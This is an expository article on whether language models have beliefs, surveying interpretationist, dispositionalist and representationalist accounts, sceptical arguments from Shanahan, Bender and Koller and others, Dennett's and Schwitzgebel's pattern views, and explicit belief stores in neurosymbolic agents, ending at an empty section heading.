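# Do Language Models Hold Beliefs? The Philosophical Positions, the Evidence, and Explicit Belief Stores in Neurosymbolic Agents

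## What belief means and what a language model is

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and their users often describe them as believing, thinking or knowing things. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these descriptions are literally true, a useful way of talking, or a mistake.

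Suppose a driver asks the assistant on her phone for the quickest way to the hospital, and it replies that the bridge on Mill Road is closed. She might tell her passenger, "It thinks the bridge is closed." Whether she is right depends on what belief requires. It may be enough that the assistant goes on to behave as if the bridge were closed, and sends her by the ring road. Or the program may need to contain something that represents the closure and helps produce the reply. A sceptic will answer that neither is enough, because the program has never had any contact with a bridge.

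Whether language models have beliefs affects how we can explain what they do and whether they can lie, and it may bear on their moral status. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that people make sense of one another mainly by citing beliefs and desires, so it is worth knowing whether the same explanations work for chatbots. On the usual definition, a liar asserts something she believes is false and intends her hearer to accept it. If the assistant believes nothing, a false reply about the bridge may be a fault in the product but it cannot be a lie, and an account of machine deception will need some substitute for belief. Moral status concerns whether a thing's interests count for their own sake. On one family of theories, frustrating a being's desires harms it, and theories of desire are usually tied to theories of belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues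 that, on many of those theories, some systems built on language models have both beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a being may need something more, such as consciousness, before it can be harmed.

### Belief, credence, knowledge and assertion

In everyday English, "believe" often signals doubt, as in "I believe so", and sometimes faith. Philosophers use the word more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) applies it to the attitude of taking something to be true, however mundane it is and whether or not the person is thinking about it. In this sense, people believe that they have heads even when they are asleep.

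To believe something is to take a proposition to be true. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "The bridge is closed" and "Die Brücke ist gesperrt" express the same proposition. Belief is one of several attitudes a person can have towards a proposition. A commuter may fear that the bridge is closed, while a resident who is sick of the traffic may hope that it is.

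A resident who hopes the bridge is closed will be disappointed if it is open, but one who believes it is closed will be mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains this as a difference in "direction of fit", meaning that a belief ought to fit the world, whereas a desire is a demand that the world fit it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) treats truth as the standard that sets belief apart from other states that represent the world. This matters for machines because representing something is not enough for believing it. A novelist who imagines a closed bridge represents one, but she makes no error if every bridge is open.

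Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which philosophers write as numbers from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A driver who has heard about the closure from one unreliable neighbour might have a credence of 0.6. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers still dispute whether believing something outright is the same as having a high enough credence in it.

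Knowledge, to a first approximation, is belief that is true and well supported. *Are language models rational?* uses this definition in what it calls the easiest argument for belief in language models. Many models correctly answer that Paris is the capital of France, so they know it. Whatever knows something also believes it, so these models have beliefs. The weak step is the one from correct answers to knowledge. As the paper itself warns, a person can come to know things by using a model without the model knowing them, just as people learn departure times from a printed timetable without thinking that the timetable knows them.

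To assert a proposition is to put it forward as true. Assertion normally expresses belief, but liars assert what they do not believe, and most beliefs go unspoken. So the reply on the driver's phone does little by itself to show whether the model believes it. The answer depends largely on what else belief requires, and philosophers have three main accounts of that.

### Three accounts of belief

Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs that best predict and make sense of its behaviour. Its two best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do: from physics, from the jobs its parts perform, or by crediting it with beliefs and desires and expecting it to act rationally on them. He called the third the intentional stance. When someone boards up her windows and lays in supplies, we can see a pattern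 in her behaviour by crediting her with the belief that a hurricane is coming, and we could not see that pattern from physics alone. On Dennett's view, having the belief is nothing more than fitting such a pattern. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess program would then have beliefs too. Readers who find that too generous can use David Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" for whatever a system has when this sort of interpretation succeeds, which leaves open whether it really believes.

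Dispositionalism holds that believing something means being disposed to act, speak and react in the ways typical of that belief. A disposition can exist without showing itself, as salt is soluble even when dry. Someone who believes the bridge is closed would take another road, would say so if asked, and would be surprised to see lorries crossing. None of this follows from the belief alone. A person who believes it is raining, for example, takes an umbrella only if she minds getting wet, so most present-day dispositionalists no longer try to define belief in terms of behaviour alone. Ludwig's lecture slides *Dispositionalism, Yay!* describe the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's version, which includes dispositions to draw inferences and to have feelings such as surprise and confidence. The feelings make this version hard to apply to the assistant, because nobody knows whether it has any. *AI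 Wellbeing* questions whether a theory of belief has good reason to require them.

Representationalism is the view that to believe something is to have an internal state with that content playing the right causal role. Jerry Fodor gave it its most vivid form. He held that thinking takes place in an inner "language of thought", whose words combine into sentences, and that to believe that whales are mammals is to have a sentence with that meaning in one's "belief box". The box, an image that Fodor took from Stephen Schiffer, is not a place in the brain. It stands for the use that a mind makes of a sentence it believes, as opposed to one it merely entertains: it draws conclusions from the sentence and, given suitable desires, acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the theory as a formula:

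X believes that p if and only if some mental representation S means that p, and X believes* S.

Here "believes*" is the relation of having S in the belief box. The formula requires an explanation of both what gives an inner sentence its meaning and what puts it in the box. In *The Language of Thought*, an exposition sympathetic to Fodor, Crane (1990) admits that the second idea is less than clear.

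Fodor's theory must also account for beliefs that nobody has ever spelled out. Almost everyone believes that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but hardly anyone had an inner sentence about it before the question came up. Fodor restricted the theory to beliefs that play a causal role in a train of thought. Dennett pressed the objection with the example of a chess program. The designer of a rival program complained that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict the program's play, since an opponent could count on chasing its queen around the board, yet no line in the program amounted to "get the queen out early". An interpretationist can accept the remark as it stands. A follower of Fodor replies that the program represents the positions of the pieces but never consults a rule about getting the queen out early, so the theory gives no reason to expect such a rule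 inside it.

The three accounts will usually agree about the human driver, since she has the behaviour, the dispositions and presumably some inner state that explains them. They may disagree about a language model, and understanding where they disagree requires some knowledge of how the model works.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes for every token in the vocabulary the probability that it comes next:

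P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "The bridge is", a language model assigns some probability to "closed", some to "open", and almost none to "marmalade". A sampling procedure then picks a token, generally one of the likelier ones, and adds it to the text. The whole computation runs again on the longer text, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred rounds. Because sampling usually involves chance, the same question can get different answers.

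These probabilities are not credences. If the text so far is the first page of a ghost story, "closed" may be very probable whatever the state of any actual bridge. "Closed" and "shut" also split the probability of a single message. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report Keeling and Street's view that getting from token probabilities to credences in propositions is intractable.

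A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the strengths of the connections in the network. A large model has billions of them, and they are set by training and stay fixed in ordinary use. Activations are the temporary values that the network computes while it processes a particular text. In the transformer, the standard design, each token starts as a list of numbers that carries information about that token alone. Each layer then updates the list, and a mechanism called attention draws in information from other tokens, so the numbers for "it" can come to reflect that "it" refers to the bridge. Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations of the world in the activations and test them against five conditions drawn from philosophical theories of representation.

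The context window is the text that the model can take in at once. It contains the conversation so far and any instructions that the company has placed before it. If the council closed the bridge this morning, the model's weights cannot reflect the closure, because they date from months ago. Unless the news is in the context window, the model's reply to the driver is a guess.

Many recent models produce reasoning text before they answer. Each step enters the context window and can affect what follows, which helps with problems that need many steps. Millière and Buckner caution against reading this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. They cite experiments in which the validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was correct, and others in which models did better after training on nonsensical steps.

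### Base model, assistant, instance and agent

The driver's "it" could refer to several different things.

Engineers first train the network on an enormous body of websites, books and other text, adjusting its weights until it predicts the next token well. The result is a base model, which will continue a traffic bulletin as a traffic bulletin and a fairy tale as a fairy tale. This training rewards plausible continuations, and rewards true ones only to the extent that truth makes text easier to predict. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to conclude that a trained model therefore does nothing except predict tokens. That conclusion mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does, and it ignores the training that comes afterwards.

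That later training uses example conversations and ratings of the model's responses to make the model produce one conversational character, the assistant, fairly reliably. The driver thinks she is talking to this character. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) distinguishes such characters from the model that generates them and from fictional characters such as Frodo Baggins.

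A company runs the same model for many users at once, and one user's conversation may contain the council's closure notice while another's does not. To distinguish such cases, this report uses "instance" for a model together with one particular text in its context window. Chalmers calls roughly this a "virtual instance". *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that he contrasts it with a physical instance, a piece of hardware running the model over some period, because several machines may serve a single conversation.

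An agent combines a language model with ordinary software. The software passes the model's output to tools, such as a search engine or a mapping service, and feeds the results back into the context window. It may also keep a memory, in files or a database, that outlasts the conversation. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, observes that a simple conversational program cannot walk over to a pot and see whether it is full of water. He thinks the word "belief" calls for less caution as designers add capacities like vision. Similarly, an assistant without tools cannot check whether the bridge is closed, but an agent could query the council's list of closures, record the result and plan the afternoon's deliveries around it.

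### What "neurosymbolic" means

How an agent records such a result is up to its designers. A note in English is one option. Another is a formula that a logic program can process, and a system that combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules of inference in this way is neurosymbolic. Symbolic programs operate on discrete symbols, and a rule of logic applies in the same way whatever the symbols are about. A neural network spreads what it has learned across a great many weights, and no single one of them means that the bridge is closed. In a neurosymbolic agent the record might look like this:

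closed(mill_road_bridge); if closed(x) then impassable(x); therefore impassable(mill_road_bridge)

The first item is a stored fact, the second a rule and the third a conclusion that the program derives from them. The language model might read the council's notice and write the fact, leaving a separate program to apply the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates thinking in an inner language with an inference of the same form, from "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale" to "Moby Dick is a mammal". But anyone with access to the agent's file can read its sentences. Somebody also has to keep them up to date. When the bridge reopens, deleting the stored fact may leave the conclusion in the file, and logicians call the problem of working out what else to remove belief revision.

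## The view that language models do not hold beliefs

Sceptics deny that a chatbot's weights and the conversation so far amount to beliefs, and a chatbot that keeps no file of formulas has only these. An agent with such a file at least has something an observer could point to as its record of beliefs.

### Shanahan's argument

Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that "knew" does not mean the same thing when said of a person and of a question-answering program built on a language model. In his example, Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it is Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she also asks BOT, an imaginary program of this kind, and gets the same answer. Alice might then say that both of them knew.

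He starts with the bare model, which is the network with its trained weights and nothing around it. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it continues "Neil Armstrong". On his account, we have asked it which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text, rather than asked it about the Moon landing. He makes the same point with a sentence about Frodo Baggins, which the model completes with "the Shire", and with "Twinkle twinkle", which it completes with "little star". The bare model does the same thing in all three cases, though they are very different for a human reader. Armstrong's walk is a fact about the world, Frodo's return is a fact about a story, and "little star" hardly states a fact at all.

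Knowing that "Burundi" probably follows certain words is different from knowing where Burundi is, and Shanahan calls it a category mistake to confuse the two. He uses a nursery rhyme to show the difference. Someone who knows that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" does not thereby know that twinkle twinkle little, because those words don't state a fact.

BOT consists of a language model and the software around it, which manages the turns of the conversation and puts a hidden passage before Alice's question. In that passage, a knowledgeable AI agent answers a few other questions correctly, which makes a correct answer the likely continuation. It at least makes sense to ask whether this larger system believes anything, but Shanahan still answers no. Bob can look Burundi up, ask somebody who knows, or debate it with Alice, and he can change his mind if he turns out to be wrong. BOT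 can do none of this, so it "does not properly speaking have beliefs". Shanahan requires that anything with beliefs about the world we share be able to update them in response to evidence from that world, so BOT's answer about Burundi may be accurate without expressing a belief.

Shanahan argues against the suggestion that a large enough network, in learning to predict words, might develop a mechanism that deserves to be called belief. He grants that surprising abilities emerge, and that a model encodes a good deal of knowledge, as an encyclopaedia does. But he concludes that its mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth, because the model has no outside standard to measure its words against. In his view, further training on human ratings makes little difference, since the question merely shifts from which words are likely to which of the likely words the raters would approve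 of.

This step does not follow. A mechanism with no current access to the world might still track the truth because of how it was formed, just as a prisoner in a windowless cell can remember which bridges were open. Finding out whether language models contain such a mechanism requires experiments on their activations.

Some readers took the paper to mean that a chatbot is *just* a next-word predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. Its author rejected that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* and wished he had worded the paper more carefully. He dislikes metaphysical claims about what a thing is or is not and, following Wittgenstein's later work, prefers to ask how we use words. When he writes that language models do not literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate to what a chatbot says, even when it would be appropriate to the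 same statement from a person.

This reading makes the view easier to accept. Alice may still say that BOT knew, as people say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, provided she does not expect from BOT everything she would expect from Bob. But if the sceptic's claim is about words, he cannot tell an interpretationist that she has missed some hidden fact about BOT. They may agree on everything BOT does and will do, and disagree only about whether that is enough to justify the word "belief".

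### Whether a believer must be able to check

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the claim that ChatGPT has a full set of mental states. They respond to the updating requirement by arguing that many dogmatic people hardly ever change their minds in response to evidence, yet still have beliefs. This does not address the requirement, which is for the ability to update, because dogmatic people may have that ability but seldom use it.

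Cappelen and Dever's next reply, that ChatGPT adjusts its confidence to new evidence, is better. They told it that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and it put its confidence that a marble drawn at random was red at 99.9%. When they added that the drawn marble was small, its confidence fell to zero. They answer the objection that the model only received more text by arguing that being told things is a way of learning about the world, and that anyone who doubts one report can check it against others. Humans also learn about the world indirectly, through their sense organs.

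That shows text can be evidence, since most of what anyone believes about Burundi came from other people. It does not show that BOT has what Bob has. The marbles were imaginary and the right answer followed from the sentences alone, so ChatGPT's answer could not have been proved wrong by checking real marbles.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument from the philosopher Grace Helton for imposing such a requirement on believers. People ought to revise their beliefs in the face of strong counter-evidence, and nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do, so a believer must be able to revise. A language model's weights do not change after training, which suggests that it does not meet the requirement. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model still adapts to whatever is in its context window. If the driver types that the bridge reopened at noon, the assistant can change its directions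 without any change to its weights. On their account, the activations could count as beliefs even if the fixed contents of the weights do not. This reply answers Helton's argument, although such a revision lasts only as long as the conversation.

### Form without meaning

In an older argument, *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on form (text without anything the text is about) "has a priori no way to learn meaning". The paper defines meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what its user intends to communicate. If the argument is right, a model connects the word "bridge" only with other words, and it is hard to see how it could have beliefs about actual bridges.

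Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a hyper-intelligent octopus. Two English speakers on separate islands talk by telegraph over an undersea cable, and the octopus listens in. It knows no English, but it is so good at detecting statistical patterns that it learns to predict what one speaker will say to the other. Then one of the islanders invents a catapult and describes it. Because the octopus has never seen anything on the islands, Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot connect the word "catapult" with the object, and that it could not pick out a catapult from several objects in front of it.

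Cappelen and Dever point out that people fail this last test all the time. Neither of them has been to the Tianzi mountains in China, but both can write about them. Someone who is wrong about everything Kurt Gödel did can still use his name to talk about him. According to externalist theories of reference, a name refers to its bearer through a history of use that leads back to the bearer, whatever the speaker knows.

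Goldstein and Levinstein apply similar reasoning to the model's activations. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model, so a long causal chain runs from cats to the activations. A sign also does not always have to be caused by what it represents. A barometer can represent a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both the storm and the reading.

These replies show that a speaker need not be able to pick out what she is talking about, but they do not resolve a worry about the vocabulary as a whole. A woman who has never seen the Tianzi mountains has seen other mountains. She can understand the new name using words she learned by seeing and handling things, whereas the octopus has no such words to start from.

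Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They admit that direct evidence of language models doing this is limited. Their best example is a 2024 experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences generated by a hidden process and found that the networks came to represent the structure of that process. But Bender and Koller claimed to show a priori that meaning cannot be learned from form, and a coherent possibility is enough to answer that claim. The burden of proof is still on those who say that an actual model has learned meaning from form.

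### Parrots and memorisation

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe this criticism, a model that has learned only to predict the next word reproduces the patterns of its training text without understanding any of it. Critics point to models that confidently assert falsehoods or agree with contradictory claims in different conversations.

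Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. Cappelen and Dever call it the "Just an X" fallacy, and reply that a van Gogh is plant pigment suspended in oil, but nobody concludes that it is not a work of art. Goldstein and Levinstein add that representing the world may be a good way to predict text about it, since some grasp of physics would help a model continue a physics textbook.

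They also list abilities that nobody trained for directly, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. This objection is weaker, because a sceptic need not claim that models merely copy. Shanahan gives a puzzle with mostly invented words. If "brink, brank" leads to "brunk", and "spliffy, splaffy" to "spluffy", a model will continue "crick, crack" with "cruck", without needing a stored copy of the series. He regards this as pattern completion, and he thinks a general enough mechanism of the same sort could solve many reasoning problems. On his account, we should therefore expect models to learn from a few examples.

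A narrower objection is that models answer from memory and use shallow tricks when memory fails. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work against this by Nanda and colleagues (2023), who trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. At first the network got every training example right but did badly on new ones. After 10,000 passes through the data, it had found a general method and did well on both. It then lost the memorised answers. Another group trained a model on the moves of Othello, a board game with four possible opening moves. They left out every game that began with one particular opening, and the model played those games just as well as the others.

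These results refute the claim that such networks can only memorise. They show much less about how ChatGPT produces an answer, since each network learned a single task. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves also mention later work suggesting that the Othello model relies on thousands of narrow rules. In any case, memorising something doesn't rule out believing it, since a pupil who has learned by rote that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia believes that it is.

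### Words without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, start from the premise that a speaker's intentions help determine what her words mean. In their example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in the window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her hearers can see what it is and would naturally take her words in the sense that makes them true, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, the meaning depended on what she had in mind. They extend the point to unambiguous words, because any string of marks could mean anything in some possible language, so a speaker has to pick out the conventions of a particular one. She need not do this consciously; it is enough that her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

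Their other premise is that language models have no such intentions. Text reaches the network as numbered tokens, many of which are not units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same encoding whichever sense the writer had in mind. Engineers can train the same kind of network on protein structures or brain scans, so nothing about the numbers it processes identifies them as language. On their view, a chatbot that prints "a bat is a mammal" therefore asserts nothing. Readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words, as they might if an ant accidentally traced a sentence in the sand. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn a good deal this way.

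The point about encoding is weaker than it looks, because "bat" gets the same numbers only at the input, before attention has drawn on the words around it. The premise depends on the stronger claim that no pattern of activations could do for a model what Sita's concept does for her, and people who think that models represent the world deny that claim. Meaningless output also would not show that a model has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who sounds out French sentences without knowing any French. It is debatable whether the sentences mean anything when he says them, but he certainly has beliefs.

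Critics also dispute the premise about intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example adapted from Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in which Lucy reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing about Peano, but she has still said something about him because she got his name from people who used it to refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen think that a language model can acquire names in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, citing Saul Kripke, that whoever borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. A man who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark lacks that intention.

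Cappelen and Dever reverse the argument. They are more confident that ChatGPT can say that Paris is in France than they are of any theory about what saying it requires, so they conclude that if it requires intentions, ChatGPT must have them. Their reply assumes what the sceptic denies, so it does not defeat her argument, but she must now show that we should be more confident in her theory of meaning than in the observation that chatbots tell us things.

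### Frankish's chat game

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, is an unusual sceptic because he grants language models millions of beliefs. He deliberately adopts a generous theory of belief, Dennett's, and applies it to ChatGPT, which gave Berdychiv, in Ukraine, as the place where the novelist Balzac married. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where Sally should go to visit the town where Balzac, her favourite author, was married. All the answers were consistent with a wedding in Berdychiv. Frankish thinks that nobody could have predicted them without crediting ChatGPT with the belief that the wedding took place there. He also reports that ChatGPT answered Paris on another trial.

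Frankish denies that ChatGPT wanted to tell him anything. Dennett's method is to credit a system with the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and a language model has no needs that it could meet by informing or warning people. Frankish compares it to a chess computer. We predict the computer's moves by supposing that it wants to play chess, and we have no reason to add that it enjoys the competition. A language model plays what he calls the chat game, in which it receives text from an unknown source and has to produce replies that would be cooperative in a human conversation. Its only basic desire is to play. So when the driver's assistant replies that the bridge is closed, it has made a good move in the game, but it has not asserted anything or advised her to go another way, and by the same reasoning it could not lie to her.

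He considers describing the model's beliefs as beliefs about sentences, such as the belief that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good thing to say at this point. He suspects that this description would predict the same replies as the ordinary one, in which case his theory would give no reason to prefer either. This is a large concession, because the driver's belief that the bridge is closed makes her turn the car round and is clearly not a belief about which sentence to utter.

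Cappelen and Dever argue that a thing can have aims without being alive or designed for a purpose. Training preserves weights that score well and changes those that score badly, and they think this history can give a model aims, including the aim of telling the truth, much as natural selection gave the heart the function of circulating blood. This is a fair answer to the claim that a thing without needs cannot want anything. But it does not establish which aim the model has, because a system that aimed only to play the chat game well could earn the same scores.

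Frankish admits that if we looked only at what people say, we might interpret them as just playing the chat game too. We credit them with more than that because their talk is part of a much larger body of behaviour. His conclusion about language models therefore depends on their only producing text.

### Models that see, use tools and act

Shanahan had already considered systems with cameras and robot bodies in 2022, and he urged the same caution about them. A model that labels a picture "dog" may be responding to a kennel in the background, because it has learned only which words tend to go with which images. SayCan, a robot system from the same year, could clear up a spill, but its language model only proposed steps such as finding a sponge. A separate module used the robot's sensor data to estimate whether each step was feasible.

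In 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein pointed to models such as Gemini that process words and images in a single network. They also described coding agents that break a large task into parts, write and debug programs across many files, run tests, and try again when a plan fails.

These systems affect some sceptical arguments more than others. *Climbing towards NLU* defines a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, so its argument does not apply to a model that has also learned from images. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that language models train only on text, which is no longer true of Gemini, one of their two examples. Their argument from intentions still applies, however, because images also reach the network as numbers that could in principle stand for something else.

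Giving a model pictures does less than one might expect to meet the requirement that a believer be able to update on evidence. A model that describes a photograph has not checked anything, and the kennel may still mislead it. A coding agent can check its assumptions. Suppose it writes a program that assumes the dates in a file give the month first. Two tests fail, so it opens the file, finds that the day comes first and corrects the program. It acted as if the month came first, got evidence that it did not, and changed what it did next, which BOT could not do. A sceptic may say that the test result is only more text in the context window, but a human programmer also learns of the failure by reading text on a screen. The argument against BOT therefore does not work, as it stands, against systems like this.

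Goldstein and Levinstein still think the question is open. They observe that an agent's goals come from its user's instructions and that current agents begin each session with no memory of the last. Neither point counts for much against belief, because a delivery driver who gets her destinations from her employer can still believe that a bridge is closed, and designers can give an agent files that outlast the session. A stronger point, which they take from Millière (2025), is that training on human ratings produces shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. A slight change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, and they call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. The replies about grounding and embodiment do not address this instability. If an assistant tells the driver that the bridge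 is closed, but tells her husband that it is open because he words the question differently, giving the assistant a camera will not settle which answer it believed at the time.

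## The view that belief is a pattern in behaviour

An assistant that tells the driver one thing and her husband another would not much trouble Dennett or Schwitzgebel. Both think that to have a belief is to fit a pattern, and a pattern can be weak or incomplete. There may be no fact about which answer the assistant believed, just as there may be no fact about whether a man who is chatty at work and silent at parties is an extravert.

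### Dennett's real patterns

Someone who takes the intentional stance predicts what a thing will do by crediting it with beliefs and desires. Critics asked Dennett whether the beliefs are really there or only a convenient fiction. He answered in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. Suppose you are sending someone a picture made of black and white dots. If the dots form neat stripes, you need only give the width of the stripes, whereas you would have to send random speckle dot by dot. If the stripes have a few stray dots, you can still save effort by sending the width and a list of exceptions. As the stray dots increase, the saving shrinks until there is no pattern left.

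"She believes the bridge is closed" is a brief description of this kind. It covers which turn the driver takes, what she tells her passenger and how early she sets off, except on mornings when she is half asleep. The pattern is real despite these exceptions, whether or not anyone notices it.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give three criteria for when beliefs and desires explain behaviour well. The predictions must be accurate enough, cover many circumstances that we can specify independently, and be easy to derive. "The apple wants to fall" fails the second test, because we can tell when an apple wants to fall only by watching it. "My friend wants coffee" does much better, since we can also predict from it that she will probably refuse a fifth cup. Atomic physics would predict the friend's behaviour more accurately, but the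 predictions would be too hard to derive in practice.

Lederman and Mahowald apply the criteria to a model that has been given the information that someone called Lu is a professor of French history. Asked about Lu, it might reply that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. The weights and the training data explain this reply, but nobody could work it out from them by hand. We can predict it immediately if we suppose that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. Lederman and Mahowald admit that models also make mistakes that no belief explains. But people do too, and when we explain a slip of the tongue by what happened in the brain, we don't conclude that the speaker has no beliefs.

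### Schwitzgebel's superficialism

In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel holds that what someone believes depends entirely on surface facts, and that the design of her brain matters only because it supports those facts. He calls this view superficialism and counts Dennett as a superficialist too, but they disagree about which facts are on the surface. Dennett includes only behaviour and the surroundings in which it happens. Schwitzgebel also includes conscious experience and cognitive dispositions, such as a readiness to draw a certain conclusion.

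His example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this won't buy a pair, winces at the sight of them and thinks a little less of a friend's taste for wearing them. She may say nothing if the friend is proud of them, and might even wear a pair herself to put off a suitor. Nobody could list all of these dispositions, though anyone who understands people can add to the list. His blog post *Superficialism about Belief* (2020) calls such a cluster a "dispositional stereotype". On this view, to believe something is to match its stereotype closely enough.

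Schwitzgebel argues that inner workings don't matter to whether something has a belief. He imagines an alien whose mind is built as differently from ours as possible. It recoils at an advertisement for plaid dungarees, would never buy a pair except as a joke, and has the feelings to match. He expects most people to say that it believes the dungarees are hideous. He also argues that we care what our friends believe because we want to know what they will do, feel and infer. If we reserved "belief" for people with one kind of brain, we would soon need another word for what they share with everyone else, and we would use that word far more often.

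People who think of beliefs as inner states object that we act *because* of what we believe. Schwitzgebel replies that a glass may break because it was fragile, although fragility is only a disposition. This shows that "because" does not commit us to a hidden cause, but it does not explain why the dispositions occur together, so that the driver who takes the ring road also warns her passenger and is surprised to see lorries on the bridge. A single stored representation would explain this. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue more broadly that Schwitzgebel's additions fail to revive dispositionalism.

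### Belief with an asterisk

Nobody knows whether a language model has the experiences that Schwitzgebel requires for belief, and he expects researchers to disagree about it for a long time. Meanwhile, people will need to talk about what these systems are likely to do. He therefore proposes "belief*", which requires only the right dispositions to behave and cognitive dispositions that can be described in terms of behaviour.

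On his conditions, a model believes* that the Mill Road bridge is closed if it consistently says so when asked and often mentions the closure when it is relevant to another topic. It should rarely deny the closure or claim not to know about it. It should commonly draw the obvious conclusions, such as that a bus using the bridge will need another route. This behaviour should stay fairly stable until the model receives contrary evidence.

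In early 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, giving it the atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 went back and forth on whether waffles are better than eggs. Schwitzgebel concluded that the models probably had no belief* on either subject, but that they did well enough to count as believing* that Paris is the capital of France. Later models may answer the manganese question correctly every time. The conditions apply to one proposition at a time, so a model can believe* one thing while giving inconsistent answers about another.

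Dennett and Schwitzgebel can therefore disagree about the same model. Suppose a model meets every condition for the Paris belief but has no experiences. A follower of Dennett may say that it believes Paris is the capital of France, and that there is nothing more to find out. Schwitzgebel would call it a perfect example of a believer* but at best an in-between case of a believer, because it matches one large part of the stereotype and lacks another. He suspects that people will drop the asterisk and that the meaning of "belief" will gradually change.

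### New names for new things

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written and have no ideas of their own. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this view "bibliotechnism", and they begin by defending it. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a photocopier and sets it off, the copies are still about Shakespeare, although nobody meant to make them. New sentences can inherit their meaning too. A simple program that swaps one name for another might turn a sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564". The result is false and perhaps new, but its words and grammar come from people. Language models are far more complicated, but their output also makes sense only because their training text did, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

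New names are harder to account for. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts using the new name. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name appears to refer to Robespierre, and presumably nobody in the training data had called him that. In a second example, a model draws a picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

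Lederman and Mahowald assume that these names refer to something and that no human supplies the reference. On a standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing. If a model can introduce names, we can explain this by supposing that it has intentions, along with beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that the examples should make us more confident that it has them.

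The claim that nobody supplies the reference is open to doubt. The user asked for the name and may have intended it to refer to whoever the text describes. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a random word generator could produce the same prompt, and the name would still refer to Robespierre. Perhaps the people who built the model meant its words to have meaning, an answer that *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends. Lederman and Mahowald find it odd that one model's words should have meaning and an identical model's should not, because one team wanted a chatbot and the other wanted to measure how probable sentences are. Both replies depend on intuitions about unusual cases, which a defender of bibliotechnism may not share.

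She can also deny that the names refer, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye do for everything that models write. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with denying it only for the invented names. The Robespierre example seems especially weak, because most of the description also fits his colleague Saint-Just. A human author would have had one of them in mind, but we can't assume that GPT-4 did, because the example was supposed to help us decide that. The drawing is better evidence, because the thing named is on the page.

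### Conditions for ascribing beliefs

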